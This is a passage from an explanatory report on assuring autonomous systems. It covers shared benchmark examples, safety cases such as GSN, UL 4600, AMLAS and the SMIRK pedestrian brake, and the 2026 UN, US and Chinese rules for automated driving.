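The scores help explain why the two systems need different evidence. DAISY's developers can ask clinicians to review its rules, then focus on whether staff accept its suggestions too readily. The drone's developers have to test its perception extensively and install a monitor that can act faster than a person.

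Adding the scores for human control and perception complexity into a single total would be misleading, because more human control usually makes a system easier to assure, while more complex perception makes it harder. Multiplying severity by probability is also misleading, because it can give a frequent minor error and a rare fatal one the same risk score, although engineers would handle them differently.

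Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are subjective. Every system received 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change, so these two criteria barely distinguish the systems. Several groups could usefully score the same systems independently, because large disagreements would show which criteria need clearer definitions.

The group also suggested drawing the same kind of profile for each verification method, so that engineers could match methods to systems, but it has not yet done so. One of its examples is doubtful. It says bounded model checking, which searches for errors within a limited number of steps, might suit complex perception, but model checking requires a precise property to check, and nobody can define a fire or a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

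### What makes an example worth sharing

According to Farrell and colleagues, a good shared example helps others judge whether a method is valid, where it applies and how far its results generalise. Its creators should state which parts of the example matter and which questions it can and cannot be used to answer. It must also be realistic enough to be relevant and structured enough for people to compare results. Farrell and colleagues regard designing such examples as a research problem in its own right.

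The two systems above meet these conditions only partly. DAISY uses input from real clinicians and real sensors, and patients helped to develop it, but its developers have not evaluated it with real patients. Researchers can therefore use it to study whether clinicians can follow its reasoning, but not whether it makes triage safer. The drone is a physical machine with a thermal camera to locate the fire, but its developers have simplified the setting, so results from a fire on a bare wall may not apply to one behind a balcony.

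The drone's developers could make it a useful shared example by publishing its requirements, models, software version, recorded images and failed tests. Other teams could then try their own methods on the same material and report what they found and how long it took. If they had only a description in a paper, each team would have to rebuild the drone and would end up testing a slightly different system.

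### A warehouse competition and an underwater exemplar

The Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC) is one such common task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs it in a simulated warehouse, where teams control a robot on the floor, another hanging from a ceiling rail and four automated vehicles. The robots collect parts into kits and assemble products, and each team can choose its own sensor arrangement.

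The competition is useful for studying safety because speed and safety conflict. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, and the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the robot is moving towards the person at 1 m/s, it stops after half a second. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time and the robot 0.3, so they must start at least 1.1 metres apart. At 2 m/s the robot needs 0.9 seconds to stop and the distance rises to 2.4 metres, so a team that doubles the robot's speed to finish sooner must keep it more than twice as far from people.

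The monitor described earlier, which checked the distance between an overhead robot and a worker, ran during ARIAC tasks. Researchers can compare teams fairly in such studies because every team faces the same warehouse, but they can't learn how a real worker behaves near a fast robot. Farrell and colleagues list moving from the competition to industrial use as an open problem.

SUAVE is a simulated underwater robot that researchers use to compare ways of adapting to problems. The robot searches for a pipeline on the seabed and then follows it, and during the mission its thrusters may fail and the water may become murky. The software that decides how to adapt is separate from the steering software, so researchers can replace it without rebuilding the steering software. Farrell and colleagues report that one replacement is a belief–desire–intention agent.

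Because the robot and the sea are the same each time, two research groups can compare how much pipeline their versions inspect. But the exemplar contains only the problems its creators built in, so a method that copes well with failed thrusters and murky water may do badly in a strong current.

University researchers in the Netherlands and Norway created SUAVE, and its users are mainly other researchers. A government institute hosts ARIAC, which makes it more stable, and companies can enter. A manufacturer could not use either one to show that its product is safe.

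### Who maintains the tools?

The case studies rely on software that anyone can download. Industry has adopted the tools for building robots much more widely than the tools for checking them.

| Tool | Purpose | Maintainer | Use in industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROS 2 and Gazebo | Connecting a robot's software components; simulation | Open Source Robotics Foundation, with many contributors | Widespread in robotics |
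| PX4 | Flight control for drones | Dronecode Foundation and contributors | Commercial drones |
| FRET | Turning restricted English into formulas | NASA | Mostly aerospace research |
| Dafny | Proving properties of programs | Open-source developers, many of them at Amazon | Cloud software, but little in robotics |
| RoboChart and RoboSim | Modelling and simulating robots | Researchers led by the University of York | Mostly research projects |
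| ROSMonitoring | Checking messages between ROS components | University researchers | Mostly research projects |

Companies have good reason to be careful with research tools, because a small university group may stop maintaining one when a grant ends or a student leaves. Even a well-supported platform can change faster than the product built on it. Major ROS 2 releases, for example, receive about five years of support, while a robot in a nuclear plant may have to work for much longer.

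The need for safety evidence is another obstacle. If an aircraft developer replaces a manual check with a tool, the aviation authority may want evidence that the tool works correctly. Few university groups have the time or money to produce this evidence, so a useful research tool can remain unusable for certification. Farrell and colleagues also blame the lack of shared benchmarks, which makes it hard for companies to tell whether a new method is better than their current one.

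### What the workshop wants, and by when

Three groups at the workshop each filled in a blank roadmap, and Farrell and colleagues combined their answers. They then proposed these deliverables:

| Period | Deliverables |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | Curated benchmark case studies, standard terms, standard scoring rubrics, evidence templates |
| In 10 to 20 years | Languages for component contracts, automatic creation of monitors from specifications, reusable patterns for safety arguments, tools that work together |
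| After more than 20 years | Systems that monitor and verify themselves, broad acceptance by regulators, certified systems that combine neural networks with explicit reasoning |

The order makes sense because the later items depend on the earlier ones. Two teams cannot combine their contracts if one uses "failure" for any missed detection and the other only for those that cause harm. A scoring rubric would let teams compare how much different methods can express, how efficiently they run and how easy their results are to verify. An evidence template could require engineers to record the software version, the operating conditions and the assumptions behind the result in every test report.

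The dates are harder to defend. Robotaxis already carry passengers in many cities, so standard terms and templates that arrive in ten years would come too late for many of the systems that need them. Some of the items also partly exist already. The neural-network verification competition VNN-COMP has shared benchmarks, and ISO 34503 gives developers of automated road vehicles common categories for their operating conditions.

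Software tools may arrive much sooner than projected in the roadmap, because developers can now use AI coding agents to build them. The runner-up in this year's VNN-COMP took only two months to build. Agreement between companies, regulators and researchers will probably take longer than the software. The roadmap lists nobody as responsible for reaching that agreement, and Farrell and colleagues present the list only as a starting point for future projects.

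### Secrecy, privacy and borders

Some of the most useful information is also the most commercially sensitive. Under the US crash-reporting order, companies may ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Without these details, an outside engineer may know that a car hit a parked truck but not which software was driving or whether the developer had designed it for that road. Teoh and colleagues had to read crash descriptions to judge which collisions people would have reported to the police, which they could not have done for a company that kept its descriptions confidential.

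Companies can reasonably object that a detailed account of a hazard may reveal how their software works. But keeping the hazard secret puts others at risk. If one company finds that its cars misread a new kind of road sign, its competitors' cars may have the same problem. Sharing a scenario is a good compromise because it reveals the sign and the traffic but not the software.

Privacy law limits sharing even when a company is willing. NHTSA removes the last six digits of each vehicle's identification number from its public data and gives only the month and year of a crash. It also says it cannot give confidential or personal details to state governments. Camera recordings are more sensitive because they show faces, number plates and people's homes. Developers can blur faces, but blurring may change how a neural network responds to the image, which would make the recording a less accurate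 test of pedestrian detection.

The EU restricts the transfer of personal data outside its borders, and China restricts the export of important data collected by cars. A developer with fleets in several regions might therefore have to train or test its software separately in each one. It could export the test results instead of the recordings, but engineers elsewhere could not then check whether the local team had labelled the images correctly.

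### When developers train for the test

Public benchmarks become less useful once developers design for them. Suppose a car fails 50 of the 1,000 scenarios in a database. Its developer fixes each failure separately, which raises its score from 95% to 100%. On 1,000 new scenarios of the same kind, the car might still fail 40. Most of the gain would then come from fixes that work only on the database's scenarios.

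A system can become tuned to a public test without anyone intending to cheat. Engineers fix the failures they can see, and a neural network may have trained on images that later appear in the test. Benchmark organizers can reduce the problem by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly. They can also change distances, speeds and lighting between tests, so that a car cannot pass by responding to one exact sequence.

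A developer who fails a secret test may be unable to find out why or to challenge an unrealistic scenario. A practical compromise is to publish the scenarios after each round and use new ones for the next. Paying for new scenarios is easier for a government institute such as NIST than for a university group whose funding ends after three years.

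## How is evidence turned into an argument that a system is safe?

A developer that wants to put a vehicle into service may have a hazard analysis, proofs about the backup controller, thousands of simulated runs and a few weeks of track tests. None of these shows by itself that the vehicle is safe, and there is no formula for combining them. In a safety case, the developer explains how the evidence fits together, so that someone else can follow the reasoning and look for flaws.

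### A small safety case

The campus shuttle described earlier drives on mapped roads at up to 25 km/h. If it responds in half a second and brakes gently, at 3 m/s², it needs 11.5 metres to stop, so its perception software has to confirm that a person is there from at least about 13 metres away. The table below shows what part of its safety case could look like, using invented test results. The second column gives each part's symbol in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing such arguments that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

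| Part | GSN symbol | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Goal (rectangle) | The shuttle is acceptably safe on its campus route |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The operational design domain; "acceptably safe" means no more injuries per kilometre than the present minibuses cause |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about each hazard in the hazard analysis |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The analysis found every serious hazard |
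| Sub-claim 1 | Goal | The shuttle does not hit people in its path |
| Sub-claim 2 | Goal | It does not brake needlessly so hard that passengers fall |
| Sub-claim 1.1 | Goal | Perception confirms people by 13 metres, with at most 1 failure in 1,000 encounters |
| Evidence for 1.1 | Solution (circle) | A test report: 3,000 encounters, no failures |

In the diagram, solid arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows point to context and assumptions. A small diamond under a claim means that it still needs support. Sub-claim 2 would have one, making the gap easy to see.

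A reviewer can accept the test report but dispute that it supports the safety claim. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 encounters without a failure support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 encounters, but only if the encounters are independent. Suppose the testers used 30 volunteers, who each crossed the road 100 times in July. If the software recognises a person once, it will probably do so again, so in the worst case the report amounts to 30 independent encounters. Those support a limit of only about 1 in 10, and none of them involve a person in a winter coat. The developer can then collect better evidence, weaken the claim or run the shuttle only in summer.

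### What UL 4600 requires

The US safety organisation UL first published UL 4600 in 2020. Chance and colleagues describe the standard as a guide to developing safety cases for fully automated vehicles. Under UL 4600, assessors examine the safety case itself, whereas ISO 26262 sets out a process and assigns levels of rigour. The developer has to choose and defend the design, the number of test miles and the acceptable level of risk, because UL 4600 does not prescribe them.

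Much of UL 4600 consists of long lists of topics and known pitfalls. The developer must address the mandatory ones in the safety case and must give a reason for leaving out many of the others. For the shuttle, the lists might prompt engineers to ask what happens when a passenger blocks the door or a repair moves a camera by a few degrees. The standard also requires an assessment by people outside the development team, and measurements in service to check whether the claims still hold.

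This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly. But two companies can conform while setting very different limits, and much depends on how rigorously the assessor questions them.

### AMLAS and the pedestrian brake SMIRK

A test report is weak evidence for sub-claim 1.1, which concerns a neural network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a fuller argument for learned components, with a GSN template for each of six stages. The method covers networks that developers train on labelled examples before use and do not change in operation.

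Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and published the software, the data and the complete safety case. SMIRK exists only in a simulator and is designed for a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. When the radar detects an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, and two further checks do not reject the detection, the car brakes with full force.

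| AMLAS stage | What Borg and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Gave the network its share of the car's main requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| 2. Requirements | Turned this into limits on missed pedestrians, false detections, position errors and speed of processing |
| 3. Data | Wrote requirements for the images, generated them and checked them |
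| 4. Training | Trained the network and tested it on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | Had engineers from another company test it on 208,884 new images |
| 6. Deployment | Ran the whole system through 38 simulated scenarios, then again with small random changes |

The data requirements fall under four headings. The images must be relevant, showing a road inside the domain from the position of the car's camera. The set must be complete, with pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, at every angle and at speeds up to 15 km/h. It must also be balanced by sex and age. Finally, it must be accurate, with the box that marks each pedestrian at most 10% larger than necessary.

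Scripts generated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures. The network trained on two men and a woman. The engineers at the other company tested it on a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. None of these three had appeared in the training images, so the test was much harder than one using new pictures of familiar figures.

The data are weaker on things that are not pedestrians. Apart from the road and the fields, the only non-pedestrian examples are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, because a simulated scene contains only what someone has put in it. A network that ignores these shapes may still mistake a road sign for a pedestrian and brake. Borg and colleagues say that how to specify such negative examples for simulated data is an open question.

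### What the monitor gained and lost

One of SMIRK's two further checks is an out-of-distribution monitor, which tries to detect objects unlike anything in the training data. It compresses the part of the image showing the object into 1,024 numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. This works well only for familiar objects, so the monitor rejects an object when the rebuilt picture differs greatly from the original. The car then does not brake, and the driver stays in control.

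These are the results of the independent tests:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

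Without the monitor, the network fails the third requirement. The monitor cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues conclude that the network and monitor together meet every requirement.

Two steps in the argument for that conclusion are weak. The first concerns the last row of the table, where the written requirement allows repeated misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the preprint's results use a limit of 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences have repeated misses, so the system meets the limit used in the results but not the written requirement.

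The other weakness in the argument concerns the construction worker. The monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of him. Since the scripts put every figure through the same scenes, he appears in roughly 29,000 images at that range, and the system missed him in about 9% of them. That is above the 7% limit, and SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues examined the results for children closely, but they reported the worker's results only as part of "male pedestrians". The monitor may have rejected him because of his work clothes, and men in work clothes are among the pedestrians a car is most likely to meet on a real country road.

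The tests of the whole system did not reveal this. The car avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 scenarios with pedestrians, including all four that used the construction worker. In the worse of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 m/s. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment, yet the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Full braking during the second or so before they met should have taken several metres per second off the car's speed, and Borg and colleagues don't explain why it did not.

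### Arguments about the whole system

In that collision, the learned component worked as intended, but the car still hit someone. AMLAS does not cover such failures, because an AMLAS argument is based on the assumption that the requirements given to the network are correct. York's guidance for the whole system is Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE). According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, it has eight stages and covers both the system and its environment, including the behaviour of other people and vehicles. For SMIRK, engineers would use it to ask whether the car should be driving at 16 m/s at all where people may be on the road, and what the driver can do when the monitor rejects the detection of a real person.

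*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a still broader argument, one that is balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument treats safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and states where they conflict. An integrated one connects these concerns traceably to the technical evidence, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, for example by requiring more evidence where the risk is higher. The shuttle's developer would then have to argue that the need to detect people justifies filming everyone on campus. A GSN diagram can record that argument, but the developer has to work out whether the filming is justified.

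### Two proposals from 2026

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies to build a common vocabulary and reusable templates. They use claims, arguments and evidence, a format similar to GSN. The studies contained many claims that a system is no worse than some alternative, with no stated limit or account of how safe the alternative is. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring in operation.

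Lee and colleagues offer four patterns for arguing that a system is safe. These cover systems whose abilities emerge only in testing, systems with no right answer to compare against, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on numerical thresholds. The only trial concerned a government office rather than a physical machine, with the language model GPT-4o replacing one of two people who score tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% when one was the model and 3.0% when both were people. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

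The results support much less than that. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in 200 tenders is less than half a tender. Two reviewers can also agree and both be unfair. The 5% limit is used in two different ways. In the pattern, it applies to the difference between the two arrangements, which would let an inconsistency of 8% pass, but in the trial Lee and colleagues compare it with the new arrangement's own rate. The patterns may well be useful, but one small trial by their inventors is not enough to show that.

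*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) deals with cars that follow instructions given in ordinary language. In these cars, a single vision–language–action (VLA) model receives camera images and a sentence such as "overtake now", and produces both driving commands and a comment on what it is doing. A passenger can therefore cause a hazard by requesting a manoeuvre when it is unsafe. For example, "reverse" is a reasonable instruction in an empty car park but a dangerous one when a child is behind the car.

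Yu and colleagues extended the usual hazard analysis to include what should happen after a safe instruction. They based two GSN patterns on this analysis, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. Each pattern divides its claim by situation, such as being at an intersection, changing lanes or reversing. They used both patterns to write part of a safety case for SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

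That exercise is the only evaluation. Nobody outside the team used the patterns, and nobody compared the result with a safety case written without them. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous or malicious instructions, conflicts between what the model sees and what it is told, and the handling of uncertainty to future work, although these are probably the hardest parts of the problem. For the second pattern, one reason they give for requiring SimLingo to accept safe instructions is that it would otherwise collect penalty points in the simulator, which has little to do with safety.

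### Updating the argument from the road

A safety case describes a system on the day its authors finish writing. To keep it current, developers can attach a safety performance indicator to a claim, which is a measurement with a threshold beyond which the claim no longer counts as supported. For sub-claim 1.1 about the shuttle, this might work as follows:

1. The shuttle logs the distance at which it confirms each person in its path.
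2. The operator counts how many of every 5,000 confirmations come later than 13 metres. If the claim is true, there should be 5 or fewer on average.
3. If the count reaches 10, the operator withdraws the claim. Sub-claim 1 then has no support, and neither does the top claim.
4. The shuttle stops, or slows to 10 km/h, at which it can stop in less than 3 metres and a weaker claim about perception is enough.
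5. Engineers find the cause and provide new evidence before anyone restores the original claim.

The threshold of 10 is a compromise between missing a bad shuttle and stopping an acceptable one. A shuttle exactly at the permitted rate would reach 10 by chance in about 3% of such blocks, while one at three times that rate would reach it in 93%. A threshold of 6 would catch the bad shuttle almost every time, but it would also stop the acceptable one in more than a third of blocks, and the operator would soon learn to ignore it.

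The shuttle's log doesn't record people the shuttle never detects, so the operator also needs a second source of data, such as a laser scanner or staff who check samples of video.

Indicators can reveal a problem long before anyone is hurt. The closed-lane incidents behind Waymo's November recall caused no collisions, so they would not have appeared in a count of crashes. A count of closed-lane entries would have revealed the problem, provided that police and road crews reported the entries the cars did not detect.

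Software updates also need a safety argument. Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for systems that change, in which the top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. Developers support this claim by comparing the old and new versions and by using indicators whose limits they set in advance.

Few organisations seem to use what happens in operation to update their evidence that a system is safe. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of machine learning in use, mostly of software rather than vehicles. It found many tools that detect changes in data or keep audit records, but they rarely connected what happens in operation to the evidence for compliance. Many of the studies described prototypes untested in realistic conditions.

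### Do safety cases work?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People assigned to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to interpret doubtful results favorably. The procedure that Yu and colleagues propose illustrates the risk. In its last step, the developer searches the system's documents for suitable evidence to support each claim at the bottom of the diagram, but no corresponding step calls for a search for evidence against the claim.

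Defenders reply that critics can at least challenge an argument that is explicit, and that developers should appoint people to do so. The current GSN standard has symbols for recording such challenges in the diagram. But the challenges have to cover the links between documents as well as the documents themselves. Borg and colleagues held two formal inspections, with reviewers from all the partner organisations, that covered the system requirements and the data specification. The inspections did not cover the step from requirement to test result, where 1% became 3%.

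A notorious accident supports the charge that safety cases become paper exercises. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. It had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Most of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and had treated the work as form-filling. Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones, written by people who know and operate the aircraft.

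Length may become an even poorer sign of effort now that language models can draft these documents. Lee and colleagues think the models can speed up the writing, but report problems with accuracy and traceable evidence unless people check the drafts.

A third criticism is that a safety case doesn't indicate how confident anyone should be in its conclusion. Suppose the shuttle's top claim depends on five sub-claims, and assessors are 95% confident in each. Their confidence that all five are true is 77% if the doubts are independent, and can be anything from 75% to 95% if they are not. Neither figure includes the doubt about whether the five sub-claims are enough to support the top claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), on arguments for the most capable AI models, points to several methods for modelling such uncertainty. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined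 proposals for calculating confidence and found that they could produce implausible results. The proposals' supporters had mostly tested them on a convenient example. Listing the doubts in words seems better than multiplying numbers that nobody can justify.

Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is also scarce. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how researchers who applied safety cases to frontier AI justified doing so by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and other safety-critical industries. Long use shows that engineers find a method workable, but those industries also have strict regulators, careful maintenance and decades of accident investigations, so it is hard to tell how much safety cases contributed to their safety. A direct test would be to plant faults in a system and compare how well teams of assessors find them with a safety case and with only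 the underlying documents. None of the projects described here attempted such a test.

Finally, developers write the safety arguments for their own products, and they have money at stake. Independent assessment helps, but the developer often pays the assessor, and both may depend on documents that outsiders never see. Publication is a stronger remedy. Because the SMIRK project published its figures, anyone can recalculate how often the system missed the construction worker. But the industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project had to obscure which company had contributed what and add warnings that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car. A manufacturer with a product on the road would have far more to lose by publishing.

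## What must developers now show to gain approval?

Under the UN rules of 24 June 2026, a manufacturer seeking approval for a self-driving car must submit its safety case to an authority. The authority can also audit the company, question its simulations and ask for more tests. For aircraft with learned components, aviation regulators instead want developers to document every step from the training data to the installed network, but their rules are still drafts.

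### One set of requirements, two treaties

The UN's forum for vehicle rules voted twice that day on the same requirements because its members belong to two treaties with partly overlapping membership. The votes produced UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). The table takes the votes from The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) and the legal effects from Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

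| | UN Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement, with 62 parties | 1998 Agreement |
| Who uses it | The EU, Japan, South Korea and others that approve vehicles before sale | A broader group that includes the US, China and Canada |
| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half of the parties taking part | 13 countries in favour |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it, and they accept each other's approvals | A template that each country may or may not write into its own law |
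| Start | 30 January 2027, unless 13 or more parties object | No common date |

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would take effect within about a month. That was too early for Regulation 185, because the six-month objection period began only with the UN notice of 30 July.

Both rules cover systems from Level 3 upwards. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and alerts a person to take over when those conditions end, while a Level 4 car does not need anyone to take over within its operational design domain. Separate rules still cover driver assistance. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

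### Following one hazard through the requirements

In 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo did not need this kind of approval for those cars, but a company applying under Regulation 185 would have to address the same hazard at five points.

A developer would first need a safety management system, the processes an organisation uses to find, reduce and track risk over a product's life. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the January draft of GTR 26, says the system must cover development through the years after deployment, with periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company. An auditor might ask who can take the fleet off the freeway after a closed-lane incident, and how many such incidents it would take for that person to act.

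The company must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that each setting is credible for the claim it supports. A late change to GTR 26, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 10 June, requires manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain. If the simulated road crews always placed cones in straight rows, for example, the manufacturer would have to state this, and its simulations would provide no evidence of how the vehicle handles a lane closed by a parked truck.

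Developers must then argue in the safety case that the system is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. According to Inside Global Tech, the car must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than Waymo's benchmark, the average driver, and it is harder to check because nobody knows how often careful drivers crash.

The authority, or an assessor it appoints, reviews the case and looks for gaps in the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios. It can ask for demonstrations, audits and further tests. On a track, it could set out cones in an arrangement the manufacturer has not seen and compare the result with the manufacturer's prediction.

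After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the cars in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authority and use what it learns to revise its hazard analysis. The cars also need the data recorders described earlier. Governments are still arguing about the definitions that determine whether an occurrence is reportable, such as when a car enters an empty closed lane without hitting anything.

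Measurements of risky driving could provide earlier warnings than crashes do. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of such measurements on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). That is useful for spotting trends in a fleet, but normal drives outnumber crashes so heavily that most individual alarms would be false.

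### Why there are so few pass marks

Japan's representative said when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The requirements for driving are correspondingly general. Sidley quotes two, neither of which includes a number. Under one, the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and under the other it "shall aim to mitigate" the severity of a collision it cannot avoid.

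A fixed test works for brakes because a car that stops within the permitted distance on a dry track will also stop well on other dry roads. But an automated car that copes with another vehicle cutting in 15 metres ahead may still hit one that cuts in at 12 metres, or fail to recognise a motorcycle doing the same in the rain. Even this one scenario has far too many variants to test them all. With a short list of official tests, developers would also know exactly what to train for. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* says that no single method of validation is enough because these systems are so complex.

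Sidley adds the political reason that the text must work both in countries that approve cars before sale and in countries that do not, so it lets each country fit the requirements into its own system.

Two competent authorities can read the same safety case and disagree. This matters most under the 1958 Agreement, where a manufacturer that gains approval in one country can sell its cars in the other participating countries without further controls. A company could therefore apply to the authority with the least demanding review. In January, Switzerland's representative asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval. The British representative replied that it applied only to those that grant one. The receiving countries therefore depend on how well the granting authority assessed the safety case.

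### What the guidance document still has to settle

A separate Guidance and Interpretation Document is supposed to reduce such differences. It explains how to structure a safety case, how to judge a simulator's credibility, how to approach confirmatory tests and which occurrences to report. The UN's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, revised the draft in September and sent it to the forum for discussion in November. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date.

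That is more than a month after Regulation 185 should take effect. GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, told AFP that a few manufacturers "are already in the starting blocks", so the first applicants and authorities may have to work from a draft.

The draft guidance introduces no new obligations, as GlobalAutoRegs notes, so it can clarify a vague requirement but cannot supply a missing one. Governments brought a long list of both kinds of problem to a meeting in Sydney in October:

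| Raised by | Problem or proposal |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Some requirements have no matching rule for assessing them, and some assessment rules match no requirement |
| United Kingdom | The definition of a "critical occurrence" contradicts itself |
| United Kingdom | It is unclear what a car must do if the remote help it expects does not come |
| European Commission | Reportable occurrences need criteria that people can measure |
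| European Commission | The duties of the company that operates a fleet need separating from those of the company that built it |
| Japan | The rules may need special requirements for end-to-end systems |

Japan's point is probably the most serious. It warned that outsiders can see little of how the single AI model in an end-to-end system makes decisions, that the model's behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. In-service monitoring is much less useful if the manufacturer can report that the car entered a closed lane but not why. Japan proposes to identify the issues first and consider amendments later, so a company could apply for approval of an end-to-end car before anyone has decided what extra evidence the company should provide.

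The British authorities also raised the case of suppliers that sell the same driving system to several carmakers and might want one approval for the system by itself. A single approval would avoid repeated assessments, but a system that works well on a low saloon may perceive the road differently when mounted on the roof of a van. After a crash, the supplier and the carmaker could also each blame the other.

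GRVA expects at least two rounds of amendments to both rules. The final drafts are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The United States and China

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) points out that these standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. A company whose car meets the standards for brakes, lights and airbags can therefore add driverless software without federal approval of how the software drives. Permission to operate comes from the states, which is why California, not NHTSA, barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

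The federal standards obstruct unusual hardware more than unusual software. For example, the brake standard FMVSS 135 is written for vehicles with a foot pedal. NHTSA has proposed modernising it for automated vehicles, but *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) records that this was still only a proposal in July 2026. Until such changes take effect, companies whose vehicles lack the usual controls may need exemptions. AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026) lists one for the robotaxi company Zoox.

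The US voted for GTR 26, but the vote did not change US law. Each country is expected to start its own process for adopting a global regulation, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to "aim to mitigate" a collision seems unlikely to qualify.

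NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead. The update may include chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and work zones. The guidance would then cover similar subjects to the UN rules, but it would not be binding as they are. The public can comment until 31 July 2027, so the final guidance will take some time.

China has moved faster, publishing its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and sets a legal minimum for market access, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The standard excludes automatic parking. New vehicle types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types a year later.

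China's required safety level resembles the UN's. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) describes it as the level of a qualified and attentive human driver doing the same task. Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* adds that manufacturers need safety processes throughout the product's life, as well as simulation, field and road tests. But China's representative told GRVA in January that the national rule would add more detailed provisions to the global text, and it differs in two ways. Assessors carry out conformity tests alongside their review of the safety case, as IGARR's *China* (2026) reported in March. The standard also specifies some behaviour more closely. If the driver of a Level 3 car does not respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a state of minimal risk, and GlobalAutoRegs notes that it must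 be able to change lanes to do so.

| | UN Regulation 185 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges before sale | An approval authority | The manufacturer | Assessors, under a mandatory standard |
| Main evidence about driving | Management system, tests and safety case | None that federal standards require | Safety case and conformity tests |
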